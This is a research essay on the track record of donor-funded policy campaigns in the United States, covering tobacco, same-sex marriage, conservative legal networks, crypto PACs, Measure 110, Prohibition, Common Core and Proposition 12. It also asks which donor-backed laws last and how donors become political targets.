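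Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, notes that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation was spending about $20 million a year by 1993 but made little progress on its policy goals until after 1996. A change in the foundation's strategy may explain the timing, since its board told the state coalitions to concentrate on legislation in 1996. But state attorneys general were suing the tobacco companies at the same time, and the FDA was trying to regulate nicotine as a drug. The lawsuits ended in a $206 billion settlement in 1998. Some of that money created another anti-smoking foundation, which spent between $100 million and $200 million a year on advertising, far more than Robert Wood Johnson did.

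The trend also began before the programme. Cigarette consumption per person fell by half between 1960 and 2000. *Ending the Tobacco Problem* (Institute of Medicine, 2007) describes how California voters raised cigarette taxes in 1988 to pay for a large state programme. By 1992 more than 500 municipalities had passed ordinances to protect nonsmokers, according to the Bridgespan Group (2017), a consulting firm for nonprofits. The National Academies note that every state had some federal money for tobacco control by the mid-1990s, so even a state without a foundation grant is a poor guide to what would have happened without funding.

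The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation hired outside evaluators, who tried to separate its contribution from everyone else's and gave up. They compared the task to deciding how much of a winning football team's score belongs to the coach. They couldn't match the foundation's grants to particular laws, though the total number of state laws rose with the total amount it gave. The foundation (2011) accepts that nobody can determine any single funder's share of the results.

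A separate evaluation found higher cigarette taxes and stronger indoor smoking laws where the foundation had given coalitions more support. However, Chaloupka, who ran the evaluation, had been one of the foundation's grantees. States with active campaigners may also have been more likely both to win grants and to pass laws. Most plausibly, the foundation sped up changes that many states were already moving towards, but how much is unknown.

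The donors who backed same-sex marriage began in a worse position. In 1996 only 27% of Americans told Gallup that they supported it. *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) cites an estimate that private donors gave the cause $120 million over two decades. The estimate comes from Evan Wolfson, who founded the campaign group Freedom to Marry with a $2.5 million grant in 2001. It leaves out most gifts to gay rights in general, which were much larger.

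The donors became better organised after losing. In November 2004 voters in eleven states banned same-sex marriage, by an average vote of 70%. The next year funders and campaigners met in Denver and began work on a common plan. They would seek marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten more, weaker legal recognition in another ten, and a shift in public opinion in the remaining twenty. They would ask Congress or the Supreme Court for a national decision only after that.

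Two sets of ballot campaigns on same-sex marriage show that fundraising totals can explain little about who wins. In 2008, the campaign against Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage in California, raised over $44 million to its opponents' $39 million and lost. In 2012, supporters of same-sex marriage raised nearly $42 million for votes in four states, against about $11 million for the other side, and won all four. Their financial advantage was much larger in 2012, but funders had also paid for research showing that voters responded better to talk of love and commitment than to talk of rights and benefits. Public opinion had moved too, and a national poll found majority support in August 2010, before most of the new advertising ran.

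Maine offers the best evidence that the persuasion worked. Support for same-sex marriage there rose from 47% in November 2009 to 53% in June 2011, after a year and a half of donor-funded organising and before the official ballot campaign began. It stayed at that level until the vote. But there was no comparison state, and support was also rising nationally. In Washington State, campaigners' own analysis credited their public education with one to three points, less than the measure's winning margin of more than seven.

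Some of the most important lawsuits came from people outside the donors' plan. Three Hawaiian couples won the first major victory for same-sex marriage in 1993. Two national legal groups had turned them down, and they paid for the case with small local donations. Leading gay rights groups told Edie Windsor that it was "the wrong time for the movement", but in 2013 her case ended the federal government's refusal to recognize same-sex marriages. Hollywood donors paid for a federal lawsuit against Proposition 8, though nine major groups publicly opposed the lawsuit.

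Soskis thinks the campaign would probably not have won so much so quickly without donors, but he leaves open whether it would have won eventually. That seems about right. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned his study, concluded that the campaign was helped by more people coming out and more Americans knowing someone gay, and that the same methods may fail for causes without such a trend. Fear of severe harm from AI might spread in a similar way after a serious accident, but donors can't control whether that happens.

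### Winning through courts and state legislatures

Donors depend less on public opinion when judges make the decision. In *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), the political scientist Steven Teles traces how conservative donors learned to use the courts. Their first attempt, in the 1970s, was a group of law firms that relied on businesses for funding. Teles argues that the firms achieved little because their sponsors wanted to win particular disputes and had little interest in changing legal principles.

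Donors then put money into people and ideas. The John M. Olin Foundation gave roughly $68 million to programmes in law and economics, a field that judges legal rules by their effects on efficiency. It was also an early supporter of the Federalist Society, which conservative law students founded in 1982. The society holds debates and introduces conservative lawyers to each other, and Republican administrations later drew heavily on its members when choosing judges. It does not bring lawsuits, so other groups, such as the Institute for Justice, brought the test cases.

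Judges from this movement now form a majority on the Supreme Court. In 2022 they ended the constitutional right to abortion, although most Americans opposed the decision, and in 2024 they ended the rule that courts should defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes.

Party politics is the obvious rival explanation. Republican presidents would have appointed conservative judges without the Federalist Society, and the present majority also depended heavily on when vacancies arose and on the Senate's refusal to consider President Obama's last nominee. The network's contribution was probably to supply candidates whose views were well known. Earlier Republican presidents had several times chosen justices who turned out more liberal than expected.

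*Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, examines one part of the movement's influence more directly: an economics course for federal judges, partly funded by business and conservative foundations. After attending, judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often. This supports the claim that money spent on ideas can change legal decisions, though it can't show what the whole movement achieved.

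In the states, conservative donors mostly worked on legislation. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez's *State Capture* (2019) describes three organisations with complementary jobs. The American Legislative Exchange Council, founded in 1973, gives legislators model bills. The think tanks of the State Policy Network supply research and testimony, and Americans for Prosperity, which the Koch brothers' donor network backs, organises activists and buys advertising. Hertel-Fernandez compared the wording of state bills with the council's models and found that legislators with little staff, time or experience were the most likely to copy the models. Donors were providing research and drafting help that these legislatures hadn't paid for themselves.

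The networks won some of their biggest victories after Republicans took control of many state legislatures in the 2010 elections. In 2011, for example, Wisconsin sharply limited collective bargaining by public employees. The change of party control made that possible. Legislators in different states introduced very similar bills so soon afterwards because the networks had prepared the text and the arguments in advance.

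### A fast win for crypto

The super PAC Fairshake got the law it wanted in about two years. Most of its money came from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz, which later backed Leading the Future. Fairshake and its sister super PACs spent over $130 million on the 2024 elections. In California's Senate primary they spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a House Democrat they regarded as hostile, and she finished third. They then spent about $40 million to unseat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of the crypto industry who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he also lost.

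In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which sets federal rules for stablecoins. These are digital tokens that companies promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold enough safe assets to back their tokens. The industry wanted such a law because it would give stablecoins a clear legal status. The bill passed the Senate by 68 to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, with 18 Democratic senators and 102 House Democrats in favour.

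Campaign Legal Center writes that industries that dominate a policy debate with their money tend to get the policies they paid for. The GENIUS Act fits that description, but Donald Trump had also promised to support crypto, and his party won the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Most Republicans would have voted for the bill anyway. If Fairshake's money mattered, it mattered most among Democrats, because the bill needed 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster and Republicans held only 53 seats.

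It is unclear even whether Fairshake's spending caused Brown's defeat. Sides and colleagues estimated that winning a vote in a Senate race costs about $200 on average. At that rate, $40 million would win about 200,000 votes, roughly the number Brown lost by. But the estimate comes from much cheaper campaigns, and voters who have already seen hundreds of ads are unlikely to respond as strongly to another. Brown was also running in a state that Trump won by 11 points.

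Democrats' later votes don't settle the question either. In May 2024, 71 House Democrats voted for a broader crypto bill. The timing suggests real support, since Brown had not yet been defeated, but also fear, since Porter had. Fairshake's network spent about $10 million helping Ruben Gallego of Arizona in his 2024 Senate race. In May 2025 he and other Democrats blocked the GENIUS Act until negotiators changed the text, and he then voted for it. The money had not guaranteed his support, though it may have made him more willing to look for a deal.

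The opposition was also weaker than the tobacco industry had been. Consumer groups objected, but few voters had strong views about stablecoins. Banks had money and influence, but used them to win a ban on issuers paying interest to token holders rather than to stop the law. If deterrence did help Fairshake, it helped with a limited bill that the president wanted.

### Money that changed no law

The campaign for a federal cap-and-trade law failed despite having many of the advantages of successful campaigns. Cap and trade limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell the right to emit. In a 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Teles and the policy writer Mark Schmitt describe more than a decade of work by well-funded environmental groups, which united behind one plan and won support from large companies. The campaign also had an Oscar-winning film. In 2009, when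 Democrats controlled the White House and Congress, the House passed a bill by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

The same Congress passed health care reform, whose supporters had used a similar strategy. Foundations had spent years bringing possible opponents, such as small businesses, into discussions, and advocates had worked out most of the plan before the 2008 election. Teles and Schmitt suggest that "dumb luck" may be the main reason one bill passed and the other didn't.

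The political scientist Theda Skocpol offered a different explanation in a 2013 study of the climate bill. She argued that its supporters relied on a deal among environmental groups and businesses, and had too little local organisation to put pressure on senators. Meanwhile, conservative activists had made it politically dangerous for Republicans to compromise. Health reform did have a donor-funded grassroots campaign, which supports her view. But two bills are too few to show whether that campaign decided the outcome, and senators from coal and oil states had other reasons to oppose a price on carbon.

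The super PAC Protect Our Future tried to influence Congress much more quickly. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, supplied nearly all of the $28 million the PAC raised for the 2022 elections. Its stated purpose was to elect candidates who would work to prevent pandemics. It backed 27 candidates, all in Democratic primaries, and spent about $10 million on Carrick Flynn, who was running for the first time, in a new Oregon district. Flynn finished a distant second with about 18% of the vote.

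The spending was very large for one House primary, where advertising should work better than in a general election. But the money became an issue in the race, and Flynn's main rival, Andrea Salinas, was a state legislator with local allies. One race can't show which of these mattered most, but it does show that an unknown candidate can become well known through heavy spending and still not be popular.

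Many of the other candidates Protect Our Future backed won, but this is weak evidence of its influence because it often chose incumbents and others who were likely to win anyway. Fairshake also backed many safe candidates. Protect Our Future's victories also led to no law. FTX collapsed days after the November election, and the funding stopped.

The two crypto-funded networks used similar tactics, but Protect Our Future depended on one man, while Fairshake had a specific bill and several companies with a permanent reason to lobby for it.

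### Why lists of successes mislead

Donors looking for a model can find many success stories. The Bridgespan Group, for instance, describes how philanthropy helped 15 successful social movements, including the campaign for same-sex marriage. A list of successes can't show which methods work, because it leaves out the campaigns that used the same methods and lost.

Suppose donors fund 200 campaigns and stay with 160 of them for at least ten years. Fifteen campaigns win, 12 of which had this long-term support. Of the 185 that lose, 148 had it too. Long-term support makes no difference in this example, since 80% of both the winners and the losers had it. But someone who studied only the winners might conclude that it helped them win.

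Funders also tend to judge their own work kindly. The Pew Charitable Trusts spent more than $104 million between 2002 and 2011 to expand public pre-kindergarten. The Monkey Cage, a political science site, reports that Pew's evaluation called its role "decisive", but points out that others were working on the same cause. The Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, says that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's money hastened smoking bans on aeroplanes and the Synar Amendment, which made states prohibit tobacco sales to minors. But Congress had banned smoking on almost all domestic flights by 1990, before the foundation's tobacco programme began. It passed the Synar Amendment in 1992, the year the foundation approved its first major research programme. The foundation could at most have helped with the later ban on international flights.

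Large failures get written up too, but usually elsewhere. *Assessing Philanthropy's Role in Policy Change* (Martin, 2021) describes how the Gates Foundation gave more than $1.3 billion to 2,600 American schools because it believed that smaller schools would teach better. The grants came to about twice the cost of the tobacco programme. Test scores barely improved, and the foundation withdrew suddenly, leaving some grantees short of money.

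A study could address this problem by taking a large sample of donor campaigns, including the failures, and counting how many changed policy. Karnofsky looked for such a study while working on the project that became Open Philanthropy, and asked several experts, including Teles, Schmitt and Frank Baumgartner, who co-wrote *Lobbying and Policy Change*. He concluded that no systematic study of the return on policy giving existed, and that the most famous claims of success were generally the hardest to check.

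He was still optimistic, because money seems to go further in politics than in most fields. Total US lobbying spending was about $3 billion a year when he was writing, a tenth of what the National Institutes of Health spent on research. A donor giving $1 billion a year to policy work would outspend the top 18 American think tanks combined. But this only shows that a donor can become prominent cheaply. The return could still be poor if opponents respond by spending too, or if most campaigns fail however much they spend.

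Teles and Schmitt think that better statistics would not solve the problem. Politics can go unchanged for years and then shift abruptly, so an evaluator who checks after three years may conclude that a campaign has failed just before it succeeds. A method that works once may stop working because opponents copy it or learn to resist it. Phone calls to Congress, for instance, lost most of their value as a signal once every group was organising them. Groups also benefit from each other's work. Campaigns for school reform helped to create a hostile image of teachers' unions, which later contributed to a backlash against public-sector unions in general. A donor who paid only for charter schools might have unintentionally helped Wisconsin's anti-union law.

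Their advice is to judge organisations over many years, by how well they adapt, and to judge a donor's grants as a group. This makes sense for a donor deciding whom to fund, but it is less useful for finding out whether the money worked, since the people who know a campaign well enough to judge it are often its staff, allies and funders. It also makes failure hard to recognise, because a donor can always say that a campaign with no results after ten years is waiting for the right opportunity.

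### Conditions that recur

Another article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review gives donors a checklist of nine conditions for a successful campaign, from effective champions to favourable timing. The cases here support a shorter list. In this table, "strong" means that nearly every success had the condition, "moderate" means that several did, with an important exception, and "weak" means that the cases conflict.

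| Condition | Support | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion, behaviour or party control is moving the donors' way | Strong | Tobacco, marriage, the courts, state networks, crypto | The climate bill failed under a friendly president and Congress |
| A detailed proposal is ready when the chance comes | Moderate | State networks, crypto, health reform | The climate bill was ready too |
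| Funding continues after early defeats | Moderate | Tobacco, marriage, the conservative legal movement | Crypto won quickly; the climate campaign lost after a decade |
| The campaign can win in several places, such as courts and states | Moderate | Tobacco, marriage, the conservative legal movement | Crypto needed only Congress |
| Few voters care and no rich opponent tries to stop the law | Weak | Crypto | Tobacco and marriage campaigners beat strong opponents in public |
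| Donors outspend their opponents | Weak | The 2012 marriage votes | Proposition 8, Carrick Flynn |

These ratings come from a handful of famous cases, so they have some of the selection bias that makes other lists of successes unreliable. Including failures helps a little. The climate bill failed despite a friendly government and a finished plan, which shows that those two conditions aren't enough and makes it harder to rule out luck as an explanation for the successes.

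Favourable political timing is the condition best supported by the evidence, and the one donors control least. They can pay for research, draft a bill and keep an organisation running, but they can rarely choose when voters change their minds or which party wins. This may be why successful campaigns have so often been patient, since a campaign that lasts twenty years will see more elections, scandals and court vacancies than one that lasts two. Fairshake succeeded without a long campaign, but it happened to start a year before an election that went its way.

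Being able to win in several places helps for a similar reason. Supporters of same-sex marriage could lose a referendum in California and still win in New York's legislature or a federal court. Supporters of cap and trade, by contrast, had united behind one federal bill that needed 60 votes in the Senate.

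## Which donor-backed laws last, and which are reversed?

Most laws last a long time, and donor-backed laws do not seem to be an exception. When governments have reversed such laws early, it was usually because the results were disappointing and few people stood to lose from repeal. Anger at the donors may have made some reversals easier, but it is not the most likely main cause of any reversal described here.

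The best figures come from state referendums. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist, traced more than 800 state policies that voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Policies that win or lose by a point or two are otherwise much alike, so later differences between them mostly show the effect of passing. A hundred years on, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers, many of which had passed at a later attempt.

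If donor money tips ten close referendums, about eight of the resulting laws will be in force a century later, but about four would have been in force by then even if the referendums had failed. The money has therefore bought about four lasting laws. This is a much larger effect than some grant evaluators have assumed, since they expected a win to bring a law forward by only about five years. However, passing a measure made less lasting difference when it directly affected many people or had already drawn heavy press coverage.

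Formal repeal is also rare in Congress. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa describes how he and Nate Birkhead classified every bill introduced over sixty years and found that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorisations or spending bills. One reason is that a repeal restores the old policy, which leaves little to bargain over, whereas legislators writing a new law can adjust it until enough colleagues agree.

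Ragusa and Birkhead modelled how long federal laws last before Congress repeals them, and summarised the results for LSE (2015). Congress is more likely to repeal a law once voters have removed the coalition that passed it. Repeal is most likely in a law's first ten years, and when a united party takes control of Congress after a long time in the minority. They found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because the laws work badly.

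Counting only repeals makes laws look more durable than they are. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, but they cut the penalty for going without health insurance to $0, which left the requirement to have insurance in place but unenforceable.

### How a law gains defenders

A law can change politics in ways that protect it, which political scientists call policy feedback. *Policy Feedback* (Béland et al.) reviews three decades of research on the idea. Much of that research builds on the work of Paul Pierson, who argued in *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher cut social programmes less than they had hoped because the programmes had created large groups of recipients. Recipients would notice a cut immediately, while each taxpayer would gain too little to care.

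A law's protection from repeal takes time to build. When the law first takes effect, few people besides those who campaigned for it have a reason to defend it. Then people start to receive payments, services or rights that they would lose if it were repealed. Companies spend money to comply, and after that repeal would mainly help competitors that hadn't. An agency hires staff and writes detailed rules, which makes the old arrangements harder to restore. Opponents must clear the same hurdles in Congress as the law's supporters did, and they now also face groups that the law created.

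Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, is the standard example. Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Lyndon Johnson was confident older people would mobilise to protect their new benefits, and older people did. Some of the programme's sponsors had also hoped it would lead to coverage for other groups, but it did not.

Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines reforms meant to benefit the general public, which often lack such an obvious group of defenders. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that the political battle doesn't end when a law passes. Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and later abolished the agency that had set fares. Airlines rebuilt their networks around hub airports, new carriers entered the market, and several old ones went bankrupt, so soon no remaining airline could easily return to the old system. The tax reform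 of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but it did little to weaken the industries that had wanted the breaks. Over the next decade, Congress restored some of the breaks and raised rates again.

Beneficiaries do not always save a law. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for clean energy, and many of the resulting factories were in Republican districts. Ragusa notes that 18 House Republicans asked the Speaker not to repeal the credits "prematurely", and he thought the law had a good chance of surviving. But in July 2025 Congress ended the credit for electric cars and cut short those for wind and solar. The law was under three years old, which fits the ten-year pattern. It also worked through the tax code, and Senate rules let a simple majority change taxes and spending without the usual 60 votes. That complicates a finding, which the political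 scientist Stuart Kasdin discussed with the Niskanen Center, that programmes that use the tax code tend to survive better.

Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies build their own support over time, which raises a more basic doubt about feedback. The explanation that fits his data best is that people stop paying attention after the vote, and neither side has much reason to reopen the question. If feedback protects laws, donors should help beneficiaries organise, but if inattention does, they should worry most about whatever might bring the subject back into the news. Both explanations could be right about different laws, since many referendums concern matters such as taxes or government procedure that create no obvious group of recipients.

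### A quick adoption with few defenders

The Common Core set out what American schoolchildren should learn each year in mathematics and English. Associations of state governors and education chiefs released it in June 2010. The Gates Foundation spent more than $200 million on developing and promoting the standards, according to a 2014 Washington Post investigation. The Obama administration also gave states that adopted such standards an advantage in a $4.35 billion grant competition. Within two years, 45 states had adopted the Common Core in both subjects.

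In most of those states the board of education made the decision with little involvement from the legislature. Experts largely agreed with the policy, but many of them had the same funders. Martin cites research showing that 60% of the experts who testified to Congress on education reform in 2011 had received money from the Gates Foundation, the Broad Foundation or both.

Few people outside education had heard of the Common Core until schools began to use it. In polls by the journal *Education Next*, support among teachers fell from 76% in 2013 to 46% in 2014. Indiana withdrew in March 2014, and Oklahoma and South Carolina followed that year. In 2015 Congress barred the federal government from pressing states to adopt the standards. Florida replaced them in 2020, and several other states revised or renamed them.

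The content of the Common Core lasted better than its name. Indiana's replacement standards were so similar that critics on both sides complained. Schools had already trained teachers and bought textbooks, and writing different standards would have meant paying again. In the 2014 *Education Next* poll, 53% of people supported the Common Core by name, but 68% supported the idea when the question left the name out. By the definition of durability used here, the standards partly survived, though donors who had hoped for common tests and comparable scores across the country lost much of that.

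### When the results disappoint

Oregon's Measure 110 lasted less than four years. Voters approved it in November 2020 with 58% of the vote, after a campaign funded mostly by Drug Policy Action, a national group based in New York. The measure replaced criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of drugs with a $100 ticket, which people could cancel by calling a hotline for a health assessment. It also set aside cannabis taxes to pay for more treatment.

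People who ignored a ticket faced few consequences, and state auditors found that only about 1% of those ticketed in the first year called the hotline for help. The state took about eighteen months to distribute most of the first $300 million for treatment, so decriminalisation took effect well before the new services were available. Meanwhile, fentanyl, a cheap and very strong opioid, was spreading through the western states. Oregon's accidental opioid overdose deaths rose from 280 in 2019 to 956 in 2022.

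Researchers disagree about whether the measure caused any of those deaths. The economist Noah Spencer attributed about 180 extra deaths in 2021 to it, but a 2024 study by Michael Zoorob and colleagues found no effect after accounting for the arrival of fentanyl. The question was still unsettled in August 2023, when 56% of Oregonians in an Emerson College poll wanted to repeal the measure completely. By then, wealthy Oregonians, including Nike's co-founder Phil Knight, were funding a campaign to put changes on the ballot.

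The legislature acted first, restoring criminal penalties in March 2024 by 51 votes to 7 in the House and 21 to 8 in the Senate. It kept the treatment funding, which by then had many recipients. The theory of policy feedback would predict this, because drug users who faced arrest again were a much weaker lobby than the organisations that treated them.

National Prohibition had far stronger legal protection and was still repealed. The Anti-Saloon League, founded in 1893, supported any candidate of either party who would vote against alcohol. The Rockefeller family gave the League about $350,000, but it relied heavily on small gifts from churchgoers, so the League was only partly a case of concentrated donor money. When the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, 32 of them had already passed their own prohibition laws.

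Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, argue that the Prohibition amendment succeeded because of the First World War, since the campaign had stalled before the war. They also show that about three dozen members of Congress said in debate that nobody could enforce Prohibition. Senator Robert La Follette was "very certain" that enforcement would fail, but voted for the amendment anyway. Congress expected the states to share enforcement, but New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923.

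The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimate that alcohol consumption at first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% within several years. Prohibition also created few defenders with money at stake, because it had shut down the legal alcohol trade and the bootleggers who took over could hardly lobby Congress. Opponents had rich donors too, notably Pierre du Pont, who hoped that taxes on alcohol would replace taxes on income. That argument became more attractive during the Depression, when governments badly needed revenue. The states ratified repeal in December 1933.

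### Proposition 12 and its opponents

California's Proposition 12 has lasted despite determined opposition from a large industry. It bans the sale of pork, veal and eggs from animals kept in very small spaces, even when the farm is in another state. The Humane Society of the United States led the campaign for it, and an arm of Open Philanthropy was another major donor. In 2018, more than 7.5 million voters (63%) approved it, according to Humane World for Animals' *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded*.

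Pork producers argued in court that California was unconstitutionally regulating farms elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected their challenge 5–4. The majority reasoned that a state may set conditions for goods sold inside its borders if it treats local and outside producers alike. It also noted that Congress could override the state's law, and the industry has asked Congress to do so.

The industry came close to overturning Proposition 12 in 2026. In April the House passed a farm bill that included the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have overridden the law. The Senate's version left the act out. Humane World Action Fund, which fought the override, reported in *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) that the agreed text released by the leaders of the two agriculture committees on 6 December also omitted it. The group counts this as the fifth failed federal attempt since 2008 to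 displace such state laws. Congress still had to pass the farm bill, with a deadline of 11 December, Cameron reported in *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China*.

By 2026 some farmers had a financial reason to defend Proposition 12. In *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, Moynihan (2026) interviewed Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who gets about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California. Maxwell isn't a typical farmer, because he also co-founded an advocacy group that opposes the federal override. But Humane World Action Fund says that over 5,300 farmers and producers opposed such efforts, which would have been surprising in 2018.

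The override was also broad enough to create new opponents. The New York City Bar Association's *Opposition to the Save Our Bacon Act* warned that it threatened state laws on food safety and consumer protection as well as animal welfare. Any farm bill also needed 60 votes in the Senate, so a provision that most Democrats disliked could keep the whole bill from passing.

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, which probably makes an override less likely for the next two years. Pork producers still want a national solution, Southeast AgNET reported in September (*NPPC Expresses Support for Farm Bill 2.0*, 2026). A federal judge has dismissed most of a lawsuit by the pork company Triumph Foods, but part of it also continues (Neeley, *Prop 12 lawsuit survives key ruling*, 2026).

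The Trump administration has separately sued states over their egg laws, arguing that federal law on egg products overrides them. A judge let the case against California proceed but allowed the state an early appeal because the federal government's right to sue was doubtful (Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). In October another judge dismissed the case against Michigan, ruling that the federal government had no right to sue. She did not decide whether the state's law conflicts with the federal one (Arney 2026, *Federal judge dismisses Department of Justice lawsuit over Michigan’s cage-free egg law*).

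### Was it the results or the money?

Opponents of a failing law will usually mention which donors backed it, so a reversal caused by poor results can look like a reaction against the donors. Timing helps to distinguish the two causes. If donor money caused the reversal, opposition should have grown when people learned about the donors, even without bad news about the law.

Measure 110 doesn't fit that pattern. Oregonians could read about the out-of-state money before they voted, and they approved the measure easily. Support collapsed later, as public drug use and overdose deaths became the main subjects of debate. The law probably got some unfair blame, given fentanyl's spread, but voters were reacting to what they thought it had done.

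Prohibition provides similar evidence. John D. Rockefeller Jr., whose family had funded the Anti-Saloon League, came out for repeal in 1932 because, he wrote, drinking had generally increased and respect for the law had declined. His reasons concerned the law's effects rather than the influence of donors.

Opposition to Common Core is harder to explain by results. Indiana withdrew a year before most students elsewhere took the new tests, and the best-known study of the effect on achievement, which found small declines, appeared only in 2019. So the early opposition must have had other causes. Conservatives objected to the Obama administration's involvement, teachers disliked being judged by test scores, and critics in both parties attacked Bill Gates. The gap between support for the name and support for the idea suggests people were reacting to how the standards were promoted, which is backlash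 in the sense used here. But the poll can't show how much of it was about Gates and how much about Obama.

The Gates money probably did more damage indirectly, by helping the standards spread so fast that most parents and legislators had taken no part in the decision and felt no obligation to defend it. Donors can speed up a law's passage more easily than the growth of a group that depends on it. A law can win support after it passes, as Proposition 12 did among some farmers, but only if it survives long enough.

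These cases also seem to conflict with Ragusa's view that repeal has little to do with fixing bad laws. His evidence concerns Congress, where each party has reason to protect its own record. Neither party had the same stake in Measure 110, and Democrats controlled the Oregon legislature before and after it passed. Poor results may matter most for repeal when admitting failure doesn't help the other party.

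### Which legal forms are hardest to undo?

| Legal form | Who can undo it | What they need | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order | The president | A signature | President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 AI order on his first day back in office |
| Agency rule | The agency, a court or the legislature | A new rule, a ruling against the agency, or a statute | A judge struck down Arizona's cage-free egg rule in 2026 |
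| State statute | The state legislature, a court or Congress | Usually ordinary majorities and the governor's signature; Congress can pre-empt | Michigan's egg law has survived so far |
| Ballot-measure statute | Voters, a court, Congress and, in some states, the legislature | Varies by state | Oregon's legislature could rewrite Measure 110 by itself |
| Federal statute | Congress or a court | Both chambers and the president, usually with 60 Senate votes | The Affordable Care Act survived in 2017, but lost a penalty |
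| Supreme Court ruling on the Constitution | A later Court, or an amendment | Five justices willing to overturn it | The constitutional right to abortion lasted from 1973 to 2022 |
| Constitutional amendment | Another amendment | Two-thirds of both chambers and three-quarters of the states | Prohibition lasted under 14 years |

The ranking is rough because ease of repeal depends on who wants it as well as on the rules. An executive order can last for decades if later presidents don't object to it. A court ruling can become vulnerable when the Court's membership changes, and no election or vote in Congress can then directly save it. Supporters of same-sex marriage also secured a federal statute in 2022, partly because of that risk.

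Arizona's cage-free egg rule shows the risk of making policy through an agency because it is easier than passing a law. The state's agriculture department adopted the rule under its general powers, without a new statute, and a judge struck it down, rejecting the department's claim to such broad authority (Fischer 2026, *Judge axes Arizona's cage-free egg rule*). Voters or legislators could have passed the same policy without depending on the department's powers.

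Passing a law by ballot measure only partly protects it from later change. Oregon legislators can amend a voter-approved statute by an ordinary majority, while California legislators generally need voters' approval unless the measure itself allows changes. California's rule makes Proposition 12 safer from state politicians but does not protect it from Congress.

A law that is hard to repeal is also hard to fix, so the form that is hardest to undo is not always the best choice for donors. Oregon was able to restore penalties and keep the treatment money within a few months, while opponents of Prohibition needed years to assemble the majorities for a new amendment. A law that legislators can adjust may keep more of its original purpose than one they can only keep or abolish.

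### A checklist for new laws

These questions come from a small number of cases, and nobody has tested them as a way of predicting which laws will last.

1. **Who would lose something if the law disappeared, and can they lobby?** Medicare's recipients could, and so could Oregon's treatment providers.
2. **Have companies or agencies already spent money on the change?** Farmers who rebuilt their barns for California have a reason to oppose repeal, and it gets stronger if compliance earns them a higher price.
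3. **Can someone enforce the law now?** Measure 110 had a hotline that hardly anyone called, and Prohibition depended on states that could stop helping.
4. **Will the public see bad results before good ones?** Donors who stop paying after the vote leave the law weakest in its first years, when repeal is most likely.
5. **How many separate bodies could undo it?** A state law has to survive its own legislature, the courts and Congress.
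6. **Did politicians from both parties vote for it?** A law that belongs to one party is a natural target when the other takes power after a long absence.
7. **Could opponents empty the law without repealing it?** The penalties, the budget and the definition of who must comply are the parts to check, because a legislature can change any of them with much less publicity than a repeal.

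## How does a funding source become a political issue?

A donor's money usually becomes a political issue when opponents can use the donor's name to link many separate decisions and a party gains by repeating that name. Disclosure is seldom enough, since public filings list thousands of large donors whom nobody attacks. Politicians and journalists react to donors much more strongly than most voters do. In experiments, voters give an advertisement less weight once they learn who paid for it, but this seems to come mostly from doubts about unfamiliar groups rather than dislike of rich donors.

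### From discovery to a ban

The political scientist Sarah Reckhow argued in *More than Patrons* (2016) that large foundations promote particular policies, commission research and bring supporters together, in addition to paying groups that would have campaigned anyway. Such involvement can speed up change, but it also gives critics a reason to treat the foundation as an author of the policy, as critics of the Common Core did with the Gates Foundation.

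An attack on a donor can develop in five steps. First, a reporter, an opponent or a campaign filing reveals who paid. Critics then find a label that links one person to groups or officials who may never have worked together. A party starts using the label, even in places where the donor spent nothing. Officials open an inquiry, which gives journalists new material regardless of what it finds. Finally, legislators may restrict the funding. Many attacks stop early because nobody with power gains from taking them further.

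| Step | Soros and prosecutors | Zuckerberg and Chan's election grants | Pew and campaign finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discovery | Campaign filings | The donors' own announcements, 2020 | Video of a talk, 2005 |
| Label | "Soros prosecutor" | "Zuckerbucks" | "Pewgate" |
| Party adoption | Republicans, including President Trump | Republicans in most states | Mainly conservative media |
| Official inquiry | Justice Department directive, 2025 | State and congressional inquiries | No major inquiry |
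| Law against the funding | No specific ban | Bans in 29 states | None |

### Soros and the prosecutors

Most Americans elect their local prosecutor, usually called a district attorney, who decides whom to charge and with what. About a decade ago, George Soros, a retired hedge-fund manager, began backing candidates who wanted to send fewer people to jail. *Donating to the District Attorney* (Hessick, Morse and Pinnell, 2023) found that the vast majority of district attorney races attracted no campaign donations at all, and that most candidates depended heavily on donors from their own districts. Progressive candidates in large districts were an exception, some of whom raised significant sums from other states.

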